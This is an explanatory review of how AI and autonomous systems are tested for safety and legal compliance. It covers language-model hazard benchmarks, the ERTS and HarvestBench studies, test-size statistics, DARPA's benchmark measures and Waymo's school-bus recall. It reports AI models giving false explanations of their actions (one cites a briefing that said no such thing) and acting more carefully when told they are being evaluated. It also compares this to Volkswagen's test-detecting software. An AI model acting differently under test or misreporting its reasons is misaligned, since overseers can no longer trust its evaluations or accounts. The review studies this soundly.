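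Given written descriptions of scenes, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best score was 74% when models had to judge how a proposed action would change the risk, and 66% when they had to judge how serious an injury would be after that action. It is apparently easier for models to recognise a danger, such as a child with a pill in his mouth, than to work out whether a particular response would help.

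Video was harder still. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40% lower with video than with text, Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by less. Google's software generated the videos, which may have favoured Gemini, although people supplied the correct answers. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the models had seen very different amounts of video in training.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, and its answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average. Even an error this small matters, because a robot that acts slightly too late cannot prevent the injury.

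The image tests cover rules about the robot's own body. For example, a model might be told that the robot can't lift anything over 20 kg and asked to point to the objects it can safely lift. Pointing to a heavier object counts as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, with most errors on rules about the shape and type of the gripper. The models broke rules stated in the prompt because they misjudged the objects or the physics, so stricter wording would probably not have helped.

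All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. Smaller models generally scored lower than larger ones in the same family, but robots often need a small, fast model that runs on board. A manufacturer that quotes the large model's score for a robot running the small one would overstate the robot's safety.

### A clearance verdict from 50 scenarios

*ERTS* (the Ethical Robustness Testing System; Chaudhari, 2026) gives each model a verdict of "cleared", "conditional" or "failed" in addition to a score. It uses 50 dilemmas from fields such as healthcare, hiring and driving, each with two possible actions. Numbers between 0 and 1 describe each action's consequences, such as harm to others, fairness and privacy. The software changes some of these numbers and checks whether the model still makes the same choice. Five changes per dilemma give 250 tests for each model.

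Two of the six systems were cleared for all the uses listed in the results:

| System | Changed its choice | Overall score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 of 250 | 0.940 | Cleared |
| Formula that minimises harm | 9 of 250 | 0.907 | Cleared |
| Formula that rewards benefits | 11 of 250 | 0.901 | Failed |
| Formula based on virtues | 11 of 250 | 0.900 | Failed |
| Formula based on human preferences | 22 of 250 | 0.852 | Failed |
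| Llama 3.2 1B | 55 of 250 | 0.737 | Failed |

Only Gemini and Llama are language models, and the Llama model is very small. The margin between passing and failing is also small. A system that switched its choice nine times was cleared, but one that switched eleven times was not, because some of its switches counted as critical, for example when it switched confidently after a mild change.

The larger problem is that ERTS measures whether a choice stays the same, not whether it is right. Suppose a hospital program recommends treatment A, which has a harm rating of 0.2, and ERTS raises that rating to 0.6. Switching to treatment B might now be right, but ERTS would count the switch as a failure.

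The scoring formula makes this worse. The overall score is the average of five parts, and one of them weights each success by the strength of the change, which averaged 0.7. A system that never altered its choice or confidence would score (1 + 0.7 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.94, even if it always chose the more harmful action. Gemini scored exactly 0.94. Chaudhari checked that it didn't pick the same option every time, but acknowledges that it may have made little use of the numbers.

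Even if the scoring were sound, 50 scenarios would be too few to justify clearing a model for hospital use. The 250 tests are variations on 50 dilemmas, only eight of which concern healthcare. A model that would fail one healthcare dilemma in four would still pass all eight about 10% of the time. A small set can expose a model that is easily swayed, as it did with Llama. Chaudhari describes the verdicts as engineering tools, not legal or regulatory certification, so "cleared" is a poor choice of word.

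Four of the dilemmas are military, and proportionality is one of the 22 numerical ratings that can describe an action. A model that receives this rating doesn't have to judge proportionality itself, so a good result would be weak evidence that it could apply the law of armed conflict.

### Paying to spare an animal

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) records what a model does in a game where it drives two tractors to bring in corn. When something blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model chooses whether to drive over it, swerve around it or leave the pasture. Hitting a rock uses 10 units of fuel and damages the tractor, but driving over an animal or a hay bale has no penalty. Swerving usually uses 2 units. Each tractor has enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything.

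This design mostly avoids the ground-truth objection because the software counts how often a model gives something up to spare an animal, and readers can decide how often it should.

Nine models made 7,201 decisions, with 30 shifts per model under the main prompt. That prompt described a score their crew would receive for crops, teamwork and "your morality", but didn't define morality. A second prompt left morality out. The table gives the share of encounters in which each model drove over the animal.

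| Model | Prompt mentions morality | Prompt leaves morality out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | Not comparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Among models given the moral instruction, results ranged from 0.4% to 98.8%. Without it, the models hardly differed, and nearly all drove over nearly everything. Every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so none misunderstood the controls.

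The instruction worked only for models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. With reasoning switched off, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 4.5% to 94.3% and GPT-5 mini from 5.4% to 60.9%. A company that turned reasoning off to save money or get faster answers could lose most of the effect without changing a word of its rules. (Claude Sonnet 5 has no comparable figure because its reasoning was effectively off in the run without the moral instruction.)

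The hay bales help to show why a model swerved. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 70% of the bales, so it treated animals differently from objects. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided 99% of the bales, and the reason given in its output was often to prevent damage to them, so its low rate of driving over animals may reflect caution about property. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that models avoid farm animals partly because the animals are worth money, though some of the wild animals might also count as pests.

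A model that spares an animal may encounter it again on the next trip. These repeat encounters made up 70% of Terra's total. Counting each animal only once changed no model's figure by more than 5.5 points.

Claude Opus 5 is missing from the results because a content filter blocked its answer in 26.5% of animal encounters. Leaving it out was reasonable for a ranking, but a filter could also block a model's answer on a real tractor. The tractor in the game drives on after a malformed reply, but a real one should presumably stop. A benchmark for deployed machines would also have to test what the machine does when it gets no usable reply.

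### How four bullet points changed the ranking

HarvestBench's main prompt contained a section on the tractor's controls, left over from an earlier version in which models steered one square at a time. None of the section's four bullet points mentioned animals. One said that the tractor flattens anything in its path without penalty, except rocks, which the prompt also said elsewhere.

When the team removed the section, Claude Sonnet 5's figure fell from 17.8% to about 3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 38.7% to about 4%. The figures for the models at the two ends of the table barely changed. A buyer comparing Sonnet with Gemini would have seen a gap of about 21 points with the section and almost none without it.

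Random variation doesn't explain the change, since three runs of Gemini with the same prompt on the same day gave 38.7%, 40.3% and 45.1%. Brazilek and colleagues tried further versions of the prompt to find the cause:

| Prompt given to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drove over the animal |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, repeated six weeks later | 39.4% |
| Without the sentence about flattening things for free | 31.1% |
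| Without the whole section on controls | 2.8% |
| With only one of the four bullet points put back | 5.5% to 8.3% |
| With a harmless passage of the same length instead | 4.8% |

So neither the length of the prompt nor any single sentence was responsible. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the section as a whole led the model to answer like an operator following a manual, though they acknowledge that the runs don't establish the cause. With the shorter prompt, Gemini's reasoning about animals mentioned morality 94% of the time, up from 65%, and quoted the flattening rule 32% of the time, down from 54%.

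The paper treats the effect as a finding about prompts rather than a flaw in the benchmark, because real prompts also mix values with operating instructions. That is fair, but it also means a score applies to a model together with its full prompt. A company that adds a page of operating instructions after the test should run it again.

### What models say and what they do

In the HarvestBench transcripts, the models' actions did not always match their stated reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that it would treat the simulated livestock "with respect as a moral agent would", yet it drove over the animal in 38.7% of encounters. DeepSeek V3.1 reasoned at one point that killing was acceptable because this was only a game, but it drove over the animal in just 2.4% of encounters. These single remarks show only that a tester can't infer a model's conduct from a few sentences of its reasoning.

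Explanations can also be false. GPT-5.6 Terra killed three animals, all boars, and its explanation for one of the killings was that the boar was "safe to pass per briefing". The prompt's only assurance was that the tractor would come to no harm. A tester who read only the explanations might have concluded that nothing had gone wrong.

Some evidence suggests a more systematic gap between models' written judgements and their choices. Brazilek and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jotautaitė and co-workers in which models' written answers tended to justify harm to farmed animals but not to other animals. The models driving tractors, by contrast, spared farm animals more often than other animals. The comparison is loose because the models and the categories of animals differ. A stronger test would put the same questions to the same models, first as a judgement and then as a choice that involves a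 trade-off.

Tests of behaviour can also rank the same models differently. An earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers had models book trips and tested whether they would avoid harm to animals without being told about it. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the trip-booking test and lowest on the tractor test. Noticing a harm and giving something up to avoid one seem to be different skills, so a benchmark that covers only one may rank models wrongly for a job that needs the other.

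When the prompt said that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over fewer than 1% of them, so the gap doesn't come from a lack of ability. Telling Sonnet only that it was taking part in an evaluation roughly halved the share it drove over, from 19% to 10%, which suggests that some systems behave differently when they know they are being tested.

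HarvestBench also applies some pressure to meet a target. As the fuel needed to swerve rose from 1 unit to 8, Sonnet's figure rose from 17% to 38.7%, while Terra's rose by only about 4 points between 2 units and 8. The pressure was mild because fuel never ran out, and Terra harvested more of its own corn than any other model while sparing nearly every animal. A harder test would make it impossible to complete the harvest without killing some animals.

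The neighbour's field comes closer to a test of rule-breaking. Every model took corn from it, which was usually the shorter trip after the first delivery. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took less than half of it. The moral instruction had sharply reduced the killing of animals, but it had no significant effect on the taking of corn.

Brazilek and colleagues think this is because the game paused for a decision about each animal, but never prompted the models to consider whether taking the corn was acceptable. The models may also have treated taking the corn as permitted, since the prompt listed the neighbour's crops among the available goals and no rule forbade taking them. Testers could distinguish these explanations by adding an explicit rule against taking the neighbour's corn and checking whether the models still took it when they were behind on the harvest.

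## How much testing does a score need?

In HarvestBench, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals in its way. Suppose another model had encountered only 18 animals and driven over none. Its score would be better than Terra's, but 18 encounters would be too few to show which model was safer. A benchmark should therefore report how much evidence supports each compliance score.

### What a clean record proves

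Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and that one test's outcome has no bearing on the next. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible failure rate to be the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

In REBAR's trial, Diller and colleagues did an average of about 18 runs per difficulty level. If a drone passed all 18 runs at one level, the upper limit on its failure rate there would be about 15%, because a drone that fails 15% of the time would still pass all 18 about one time in 20.

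Higher reliability takes far more runs, and each failure along the way adds to the number:

| Reliability to show with 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A team has to choose its row and column before testing starts. If it keeps adding runs until the record looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

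The confidence level matters as much as the reliability. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, and at that level 69 runs without a failure are enough to claim 99% reliability. A buyer who reads "99% reliable" also needs to know the confidence level.

Exposing a serious fault takes much less testing than ruling one out. A drone with a 50% failure rate would have only about a 1.5% chance of failing 14 or more of 18 runs, so a tester who saw 14 failures could be fairly sure that the true rate was above 50%. REBAR's small trial can therefore support a warning about bystanders, but it couldn't have shown that a drone was safe near them.

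The formula also requires n to be the number of occasions on which the drone could have broken the rule in question. If a bystander comes near the target in two of the 18 runs, only those two test the drone's restraint. If it passes both, its failure rate could still be as high as 78%.

A score also depends on the mix of scenes in the test, and REBAR does not draw its scenes in the proportions that a drone would meet on real missions. If a drone fails 1% of runs in empty country and 30% in crowded places, a test with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of 15.5%. The true rate would be about 4% for an operator who flies 90% of missions over empty country, and about 27% for one who flies 90% over crowded places. Testers can correct for this by reporting each condition separately, but then they need enough runs in each.

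### Road deaths and driverless miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied the same formula to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

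That is the best case because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars were about as deadly as human drivers and a regulator wanted to know their death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. About 96 people would die during that driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before release.

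Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles when they wrote. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It added about 50 million in three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, so it very probably passed 275 million in July.

Reaching that number isn't enough to show how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. The calculation requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. The American average of 1.09 also includes motorways and icy roads, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five areas with little or no snow, where the human death rate may be higher or lower.

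The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting them would weaken the statistics, and researchers do the same for other safety technology. But the formula assumes a single system with a constant failure rate. If Waymo replaced its software every three months, each version would drive about 50 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on one version's death rate would be about 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human average. Counting old miles as evidence about new software requires an argument that the update made nothing worse.

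More frequent events take less testing to measure. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Over about 50 million of Waymo's miles, the IIHS found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic.

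This is good evidence about crashes on those streets, but only indirect evidence of legal compliance, because a car that runs a red light at an empty junction breaks the law without hitting anyone. Cars break traffic rules far more often than they kill people, so testers can detect violations with less driving. If a car ignores one red light in 1,000, a tester who records it at 3,000 red lights has about a 95% chance of seeing it run at least one.

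### Why 3,000 variants are not 3,000 tests

Simulation can supply many tests, but the formula assumes they are independent, and variants of one scene have a lot in common. If a drone passed 3,000 of REBAR's variants, the formula would put its failure rate below 0.1%, but that limit may be too low.

Suppose the 3,000 variants come from ten simulated villages, with 300 versions of each. If the drone's success depends entirely on the layout of the village, it has really passed ten tests, and the upper limit is 26%. The truth probably lies somewhere in between. Survey statisticians estimate it with a standard correction:

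effective number of tests = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here N is the total number of runs, m is the number from each village, and r measures how alike the results from one village are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different villages) to 1 (identical). Even if r is only 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 97 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 3%. Testers can't estimate r from a perfect record, because without any failures they can't see whether failures cluster by village. Adding new villages would help more than adding versions of the same ten.

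But adding villages doesn't correct mistakes in the simulator. If simulated people stand out from the background more clearly than real people do, every run overstates how well the drone would see real people. Extra runs make the estimate more precise but don't remove this error.

Extra runs also don't help with events that nobody put in the simulator. If one real mission in 50 involved such an event and the drone handled every one badly, its failure rate in the field would be about 2%, even if its simulated rate were almost zero. Testers could reduce the field rate only by finding the missing events, for example by comparing their simulated scenes with recordings of past missions.

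Large sets of variants are still useful for finding faults. For example, engineers can use them to find that a drone starts to fail when fog reaches level 4 or when a bystander stands behind a wall. They can then replay the exact run after changing the software.

### How well do simulated results carry over?

A simulator can miss failures that would happen in reality, which gives testers false confidence, or produce failures that would not, which wastes engineers' time. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of this problem. It cites experiments in which failures found in simulation only partly carried over to a physical vehicle, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

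Most of the 235 studies (76%) tried to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, for instance by making the images or the traffic more realistic. Nearly all reported some check, but only 61 used more than one type of measurement, such as the quality of the sensor data together with the car's behaviour. A compliance benchmark needs evidence that a car that fails in the simulator would also fail on the road, and a study may not provide this even if it shows that its simulated images look more like photographs.

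An experiment with a small model car gives a more direct answer. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, sent it round two indoor tracks with obstacles, under two kinds of driving software. They ran matching tests in four ways:

- entirely in simulation;
- with the real car moving but receiving simulated sensor data;
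- with the real car receiving real sensor data, into which software inserted virtual objects;
- entirely in reality.

Some failures did not carry over from one set-up to another. Differences in what the car saw changed its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. The third set-up, with virtual objects in real images, reproduced real failures most closely. The tests used only one small car on indoor tracks with stationary obstacles, so the gap between set-ups may be quite different for a full-sized car or a drone. The finding about vision is still a reason for caution with REBAR, whose drone relies on simulated camera images.

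DARPA accepted that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors record. It argued that this matters less for ASIMOV because the program is about how weapons reason, not how well they detect objects. The argument is reasonable for tests that give the drone a perfect list of objects, but weaker when the drone has to work from images, because a careful drone holds back when it is unsure what it sees. If simulated images make it more or less certain than real ones would, how often it holds back in the test will differ from how often it does in the field.

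Waymo has both simulated and real-world results for its driving software, but they measure different outcomes. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. On real streets, the company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers have. Both results favor the software over human drivers, but they do not show that the simulator predicts individual failures.

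There is less evidence for systems used at sea and in war, because neither Lercher and colleagues' ship encounters nor REBAR's drone missions have a field trial to compare with.

A team that wanted to check its simulator could run matched scenes in both worlds and compare the verdicts. With invented figures for 100 scenes, the result might look like this:

| | Passed in the field | Failed in the field |
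|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 88 | 4 |
| Failed in simulation | 6 | 2 |

The verdicts agree in 90 of 100 scenes, but the simulator caught only two of the six real failures, and six of its eight alarms were false. When failures are rare, the agreement rate can be high because nearly everything passes, so a team should report how many real failures the simulator caught.

### DARPA's three tests of a benchmark

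The benchmark itself also needs testing. DARPA set three measures for its ASIMOV contractors and gave a worked example of each.

| Measure | What it measures | DARPA's example | Target in phase 1 | Target in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of situations that the benchmark can assess | It accurately measures 800 of 1,000 situations, or 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | How steady the scores are when a situation changes slightly | 30 of 50 similar situations get the same scores, or 60% | 68% | 95% |
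| Compactness | How far the team can cut the inputs without losing effectiveness | 40 inputs do the work of 100, a ratio of 2.5 | None | Undecided |

The slight changes in the repeatability test include switching from camera images to radar and losing one of the points where testers read data from the weapon's software. DARPA expected the user community to identify more than 100 conditions for a benchmark to cover.

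It is unclear how much coverage a compact benchmark must keep. DARPA defines compactness as keeping 90% of the coverage reached in the first phase, so a benchmark that had just met the 80% target would need to cover only 72% of situations. But in the example, the smaller benchmark has 90% coverage, and the general target for the second phase is 95%. Cutting inputs could also remove the ones that matter most. An observable for a rare situation, such as a soldier surrendering, would add little to average coverage and might be among the first removed.

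A useless benchmark could do well on all three measures. For example, a benchmark could grade every drone by its camera's resolution, which would give a commander no information about how the drone treats bystanders. It would produce a grade in every situation without an error, so its coverage would be 100%. The grade would never change with the scene, so its repeatability would also be 100%. It would need one input where a serious benchmark might need 100, so its compactness would be 100.

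DARPA's wording partly rules this out. DARPA defines repeatability as the share of trials in which the benchmark returns the *correct* level, but its example counts scores that are the *same*, and a benchmark can give the same wrong score every time. For coverage, DARPA explains "accurately" as "correctly, or without outputting an error", which allows either reading. If DARPA meant "correct" strictly, somebody has to know the correct level before the benchmark runs.

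DARPA does not specify who that is. It has each contractor propose both the ground truth and the definitions of the levels. A contractor could therefore define "level 5", write the correct answers for it, and show that the benchmark agrees with those answers. DARPA planned outside checks by its government team and its advisory group, but if these groups disagreed with the contractor's answers, DARPA's definitions would not settle whose answers counted.

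Some checks on validity do not depend on the contractor's key. Testers could build versions of a drone with known faults, such as one that ignores bystanders behind it and one that ignores no-fly zones after losing its GPS signal. A valid benchmark should score each faulty version lower on the relevant attribute than the version without faults. Testers could also ask a panel of military lawyers, operators and civilians who had not seen the scores to rank recorded missions, then compare the panel's ranking with the benchmark's. Panel members would sometimes disagree with each other, and those cases would show which levels depend on a contested judgement.

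### Systems fitted to the test

Even a valid test loses its value if the system behaves differently during the test. In September 2015, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their pollution controls in full only during the test, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate and repeatable, but they described a mode of operation that drivers rarely used. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment.

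Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately. A model that learns from data could pick up a similar habit without anyone intending it, if it does better in training by behaving well in situations that look like tests. Some language models can recognise an evaluation, and Claude Sonnet 5 drove over about half as many animals when HarvestBench's prompt mentioned an evaluation. An inspector couldn't find this habit by searching the code, as they can with ordinary software, because a trained model has no line of code that detects the test.

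A score can also be too high because the company chose which version to submit after seeing the test results. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a drone, each with a true failure rate of 15%, and tests each one 18 times. The chance that at least one version passes all 18 runs is about 67%. If the company submits that version and reports its 18 passes, every figure in the report is true, but the clean record is mostly due to luck. The 95% limit applies only if the company chose the system before seeing the results.

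### Hidden tests, independent testers and monitoring

Hidden test sets make it harder for developers to fit a system to particular questions. The company above would have to pick one drone before testing it on 18 unseen scenes, and that drone would have only about a 5% chance of a clean record. This works only if the benchmark limits how many versions the company can submit. If the company may submit all 20 and publish the best result, its chance of a clean record is 67%, the same as before.

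Every score also reveals something about the hidden scenes, so testers have to replace them regularly. REBAR's software can generate new variants easily, but a developer who knows the simulator could still tune a drone to the way it depicts villages and people. Secrecy also limits public scrutiny, because a lawyer can't object to a wrong answer in a key that only the testing team may read. Testers could publish the scoring rules and a sample of scenes at the start, then release the other scenes after retiring them.

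Independent testers have less reason to choose the most flattering result. The IIHS study is useful partly because insurers lose money if they underestimate crashes. It found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, though for an earlier period. But it covered driving from 2021 to 2024 and appeared in July 2026, too late to inform decisions about the software of those years. Testers who use the developer's simulator also repeat its errors, and those who depend on the developer for access or payment may hesitate to publish a bad result.

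Monitoring after release is the only one of the three that observes the system in use. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) reports an argument that nobody can fully verify a complex autonomous system at the design stage, so checks must continue while it runs. This applies especially to systems that keep learning or adapting, because they may have changed since they were last tested. The paper also describes combining several kinds of evidence, such as mathematical proofs and physical tests. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses is more convincing than another thousand runs of the same kind of test.

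A monitor needs a way to determine what the right behaviour was, and Chance and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. A car's computer can check the car's speed against a limit. But if a drone mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, its log will record a troop carrier, and in a war nobody may be able to visit the site and correct the record.

The choice of what to record can also hide problems. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the police data for human drivers, but a car can contribute to a crash without any contact. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that company dashboards of overall figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. The IIHS's president, David Harkey,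 warns in the same article that the current system for collecting crash data is not good enough for continuous monitoring as driverless services expand.

Monitoring also exposes people to the failures it is meant to find. Operators can limit the harm by starting with a few machines in easy conditions and by watching for warning signs that are more common than injuries. For the search drone, they could track how often it marks a target that has a person within 100 metres of it. If that happened in 5% of simulated missions and 20% of the first real ones, they could ground the drone before anyone was hurt.

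## What does a score tell those who deploy and use a system?

How useful a result is depends on who reads it and what that person can do about it. For example, an operator might ground a drone because one figure shows that it marks too many targets near people. A readiness level for the whole drone would not have helped the operator make that decision.

### Three readers

| Reader | Decision | Most useful form of result |
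|---|---|---|
| Developer or regulator | Whether to release the system, and with what restrictions | A profile: a separate result for each requirement, with its pass mark and the number of relevant tests |
| Commander or operator | Whether to use it for this task, here and today | A short list of conditions to avoid |
| Passenger or member of the public | Whether to get in, or whether to accept the service in their street | One number for comparison, plus a record of any breach that affects them |

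A developer can change the software and a regulator can require changes, so both need to see each weakness separately. A commander usually receives a finished system and can only decide where and when to use it. Forty-three scores, one for each of REBAR's key attributes, would be a poor guide to that decision an hour before a mission.

A single score is most useful when the alternative is scored on the same measure. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi can reasonably compare 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with 3.77. A parent whose child gets off a school bus on a busy road wants to know whether the cars stop for the bus, and can learn little about that from crash rates.

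### A statement of limits for the search drone

Diller and colleagues give their advice on deployment in a single clause, after a chart of scores for five attributes. A commander could make better use of something like this:

The search drone is unsuitable for use where civilians are likely to be near a target, because in testing it often marked targets with bystanders close by, even in the easier tests. A mark does not mean that the area is clear of people, and no safe distance from bystanders has been established. The drone recognised people and vehicles well and usually completed its mission, but these results come from simulated searches, not real flights. The limits apply to the software version tested, and the drone needs testing again after any update.

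The prohibition comes first because some readers will stop there. The second line is there because a commander who hears that the drone recognises bystanders well may wrongly assume that it takes them into account. The third is there because the published trial gives no units for how close its bystanders were. Until someone repeats the trial at known distances, the commander has to decide what "near" means.

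"Likely" is vague too, but a commander with the right figure can make a more precise estimate. Suppose the drone fails to hold back in 80% of cases where a bystander is near the target, and the commander estimates from local knowledge that one target in 20 has a bystander nearby. The drone would then wrongly mark about one target in 25. This calculation requires the failure rate for restraint, which an overall readiness level doesn't provide.

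A manufacturer might want to add "unless an operator checks every mark". That could be a good safeguard, but the trial tested the drone alone, so nobody knows how many bad marks an operator would catch.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo does not use a single score to decide whether new driving software is ready. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how the company reviews twelve criteria together. They fall roughly into three groups:

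| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| How the car drives | Avoiding collisions that others start; predicted collision rate; improper stops and delays to others; compliance with road rules; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people; performance in situations with a high potential for injury |
| Attacks and bugs | Cybersecurity; the worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Whether the safety work is complete | Hazard analysis; verification of requirements; management of open risks; monitoring on the road |

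The criterion for road rules resembles the translation of traffic law into formulas. Staff interpret each rule and turn it into testable requirements. The software must reach minimum scores on specified groups of scenarios, and for the most important rules, its predicted rate of breaches or successes must meet a target. People also review a sample of the events.

Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources in a fully numerical way. Instead, Waymo sets or reconfirms a target for each criterion before the evaluation, and senior staff weigh the results together. No criterion formally outranks the others. A single event can block a release, and has done so, but failing one criterion does not automatically block it.

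This profile sets no minimum for legal compliance. That has some merit, since a car that sometimes stops a few centimetres past a white line doesn't need to be kept off the road. But the paper gives no targets, so an outsider can't tell how much illegal driving Waymo would accept from a car with a good crash record. Favarò and colleagues think industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks later, once they have settled which measures to use.

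The release decision passes through three levels at Waymo. The owner of each method reports on the new release, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. The staff who write the safety case and test its reasoning are independent of the people who run the methods, but they also work for Waymo.

Approval also covers how Waymo may use the software. The board can exclude dense fog, introduce the release in stages, cap the fleet's mileage or divide the miles unevenly between cities. If a release is likely to cause one serious crash per 10 million miles, a cap of one million miles reduces the expected number of such crashes to 0.1 without making the car drive any better. So the reviewers read a profile and give the people running the fleet mainly a set of conditions.

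Waymo has also tightened those conditions after finding faults, including in two 2026 recalls for which it had no finished repair. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, and it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps because the cars could drive into standing water.

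### The stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo's software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what others would do, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and made it drive on.

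Two of Waymo's own criteria conflict here, because a car that waits for a school bus obeys the law but also holds up traffic. The remedy was in effect a ranking like those in a rulebook, with staying stopped for a school bus now taking priority over getting out of another vehicle's way.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph and then passes before the bus retracts its stop arm |
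| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report of an incident in Atlanta |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a software fix on all affected vehicles |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car with the fix passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| 23 January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opens its own inquiry |
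| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles |

According to NHTSA, the car in the Atlanta case stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and past children who were getting off. The December recall involved no new repair because every car already had the fix.

There is no single count of the violations. Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025. In a message to the company, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, referred to 19 documented incidents in Austin. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had recorded 23 by late January 2026, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since the previous May. NHTSA has its own total but treats it as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo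 School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an account of the filing by Bot Mutiny, a small news site.

NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. This shows that the problem continued, but not that the fix achieved nothing. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards may have been several times longer. If there were ten incidents in the first two months and 20 in the next ten, two-thirds would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from five to two. Outsiders can't calculate the actual rates without NHTSA's total and its dates.

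At least one later case had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) preliminarily found that the car in Austin on 12 January was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A test of the software alone could have missed this failure, because the remote assistant made the mistake. Since an operator could also make a mistake, the search drone's statement of limits has no exception for marks that an operator has checked.

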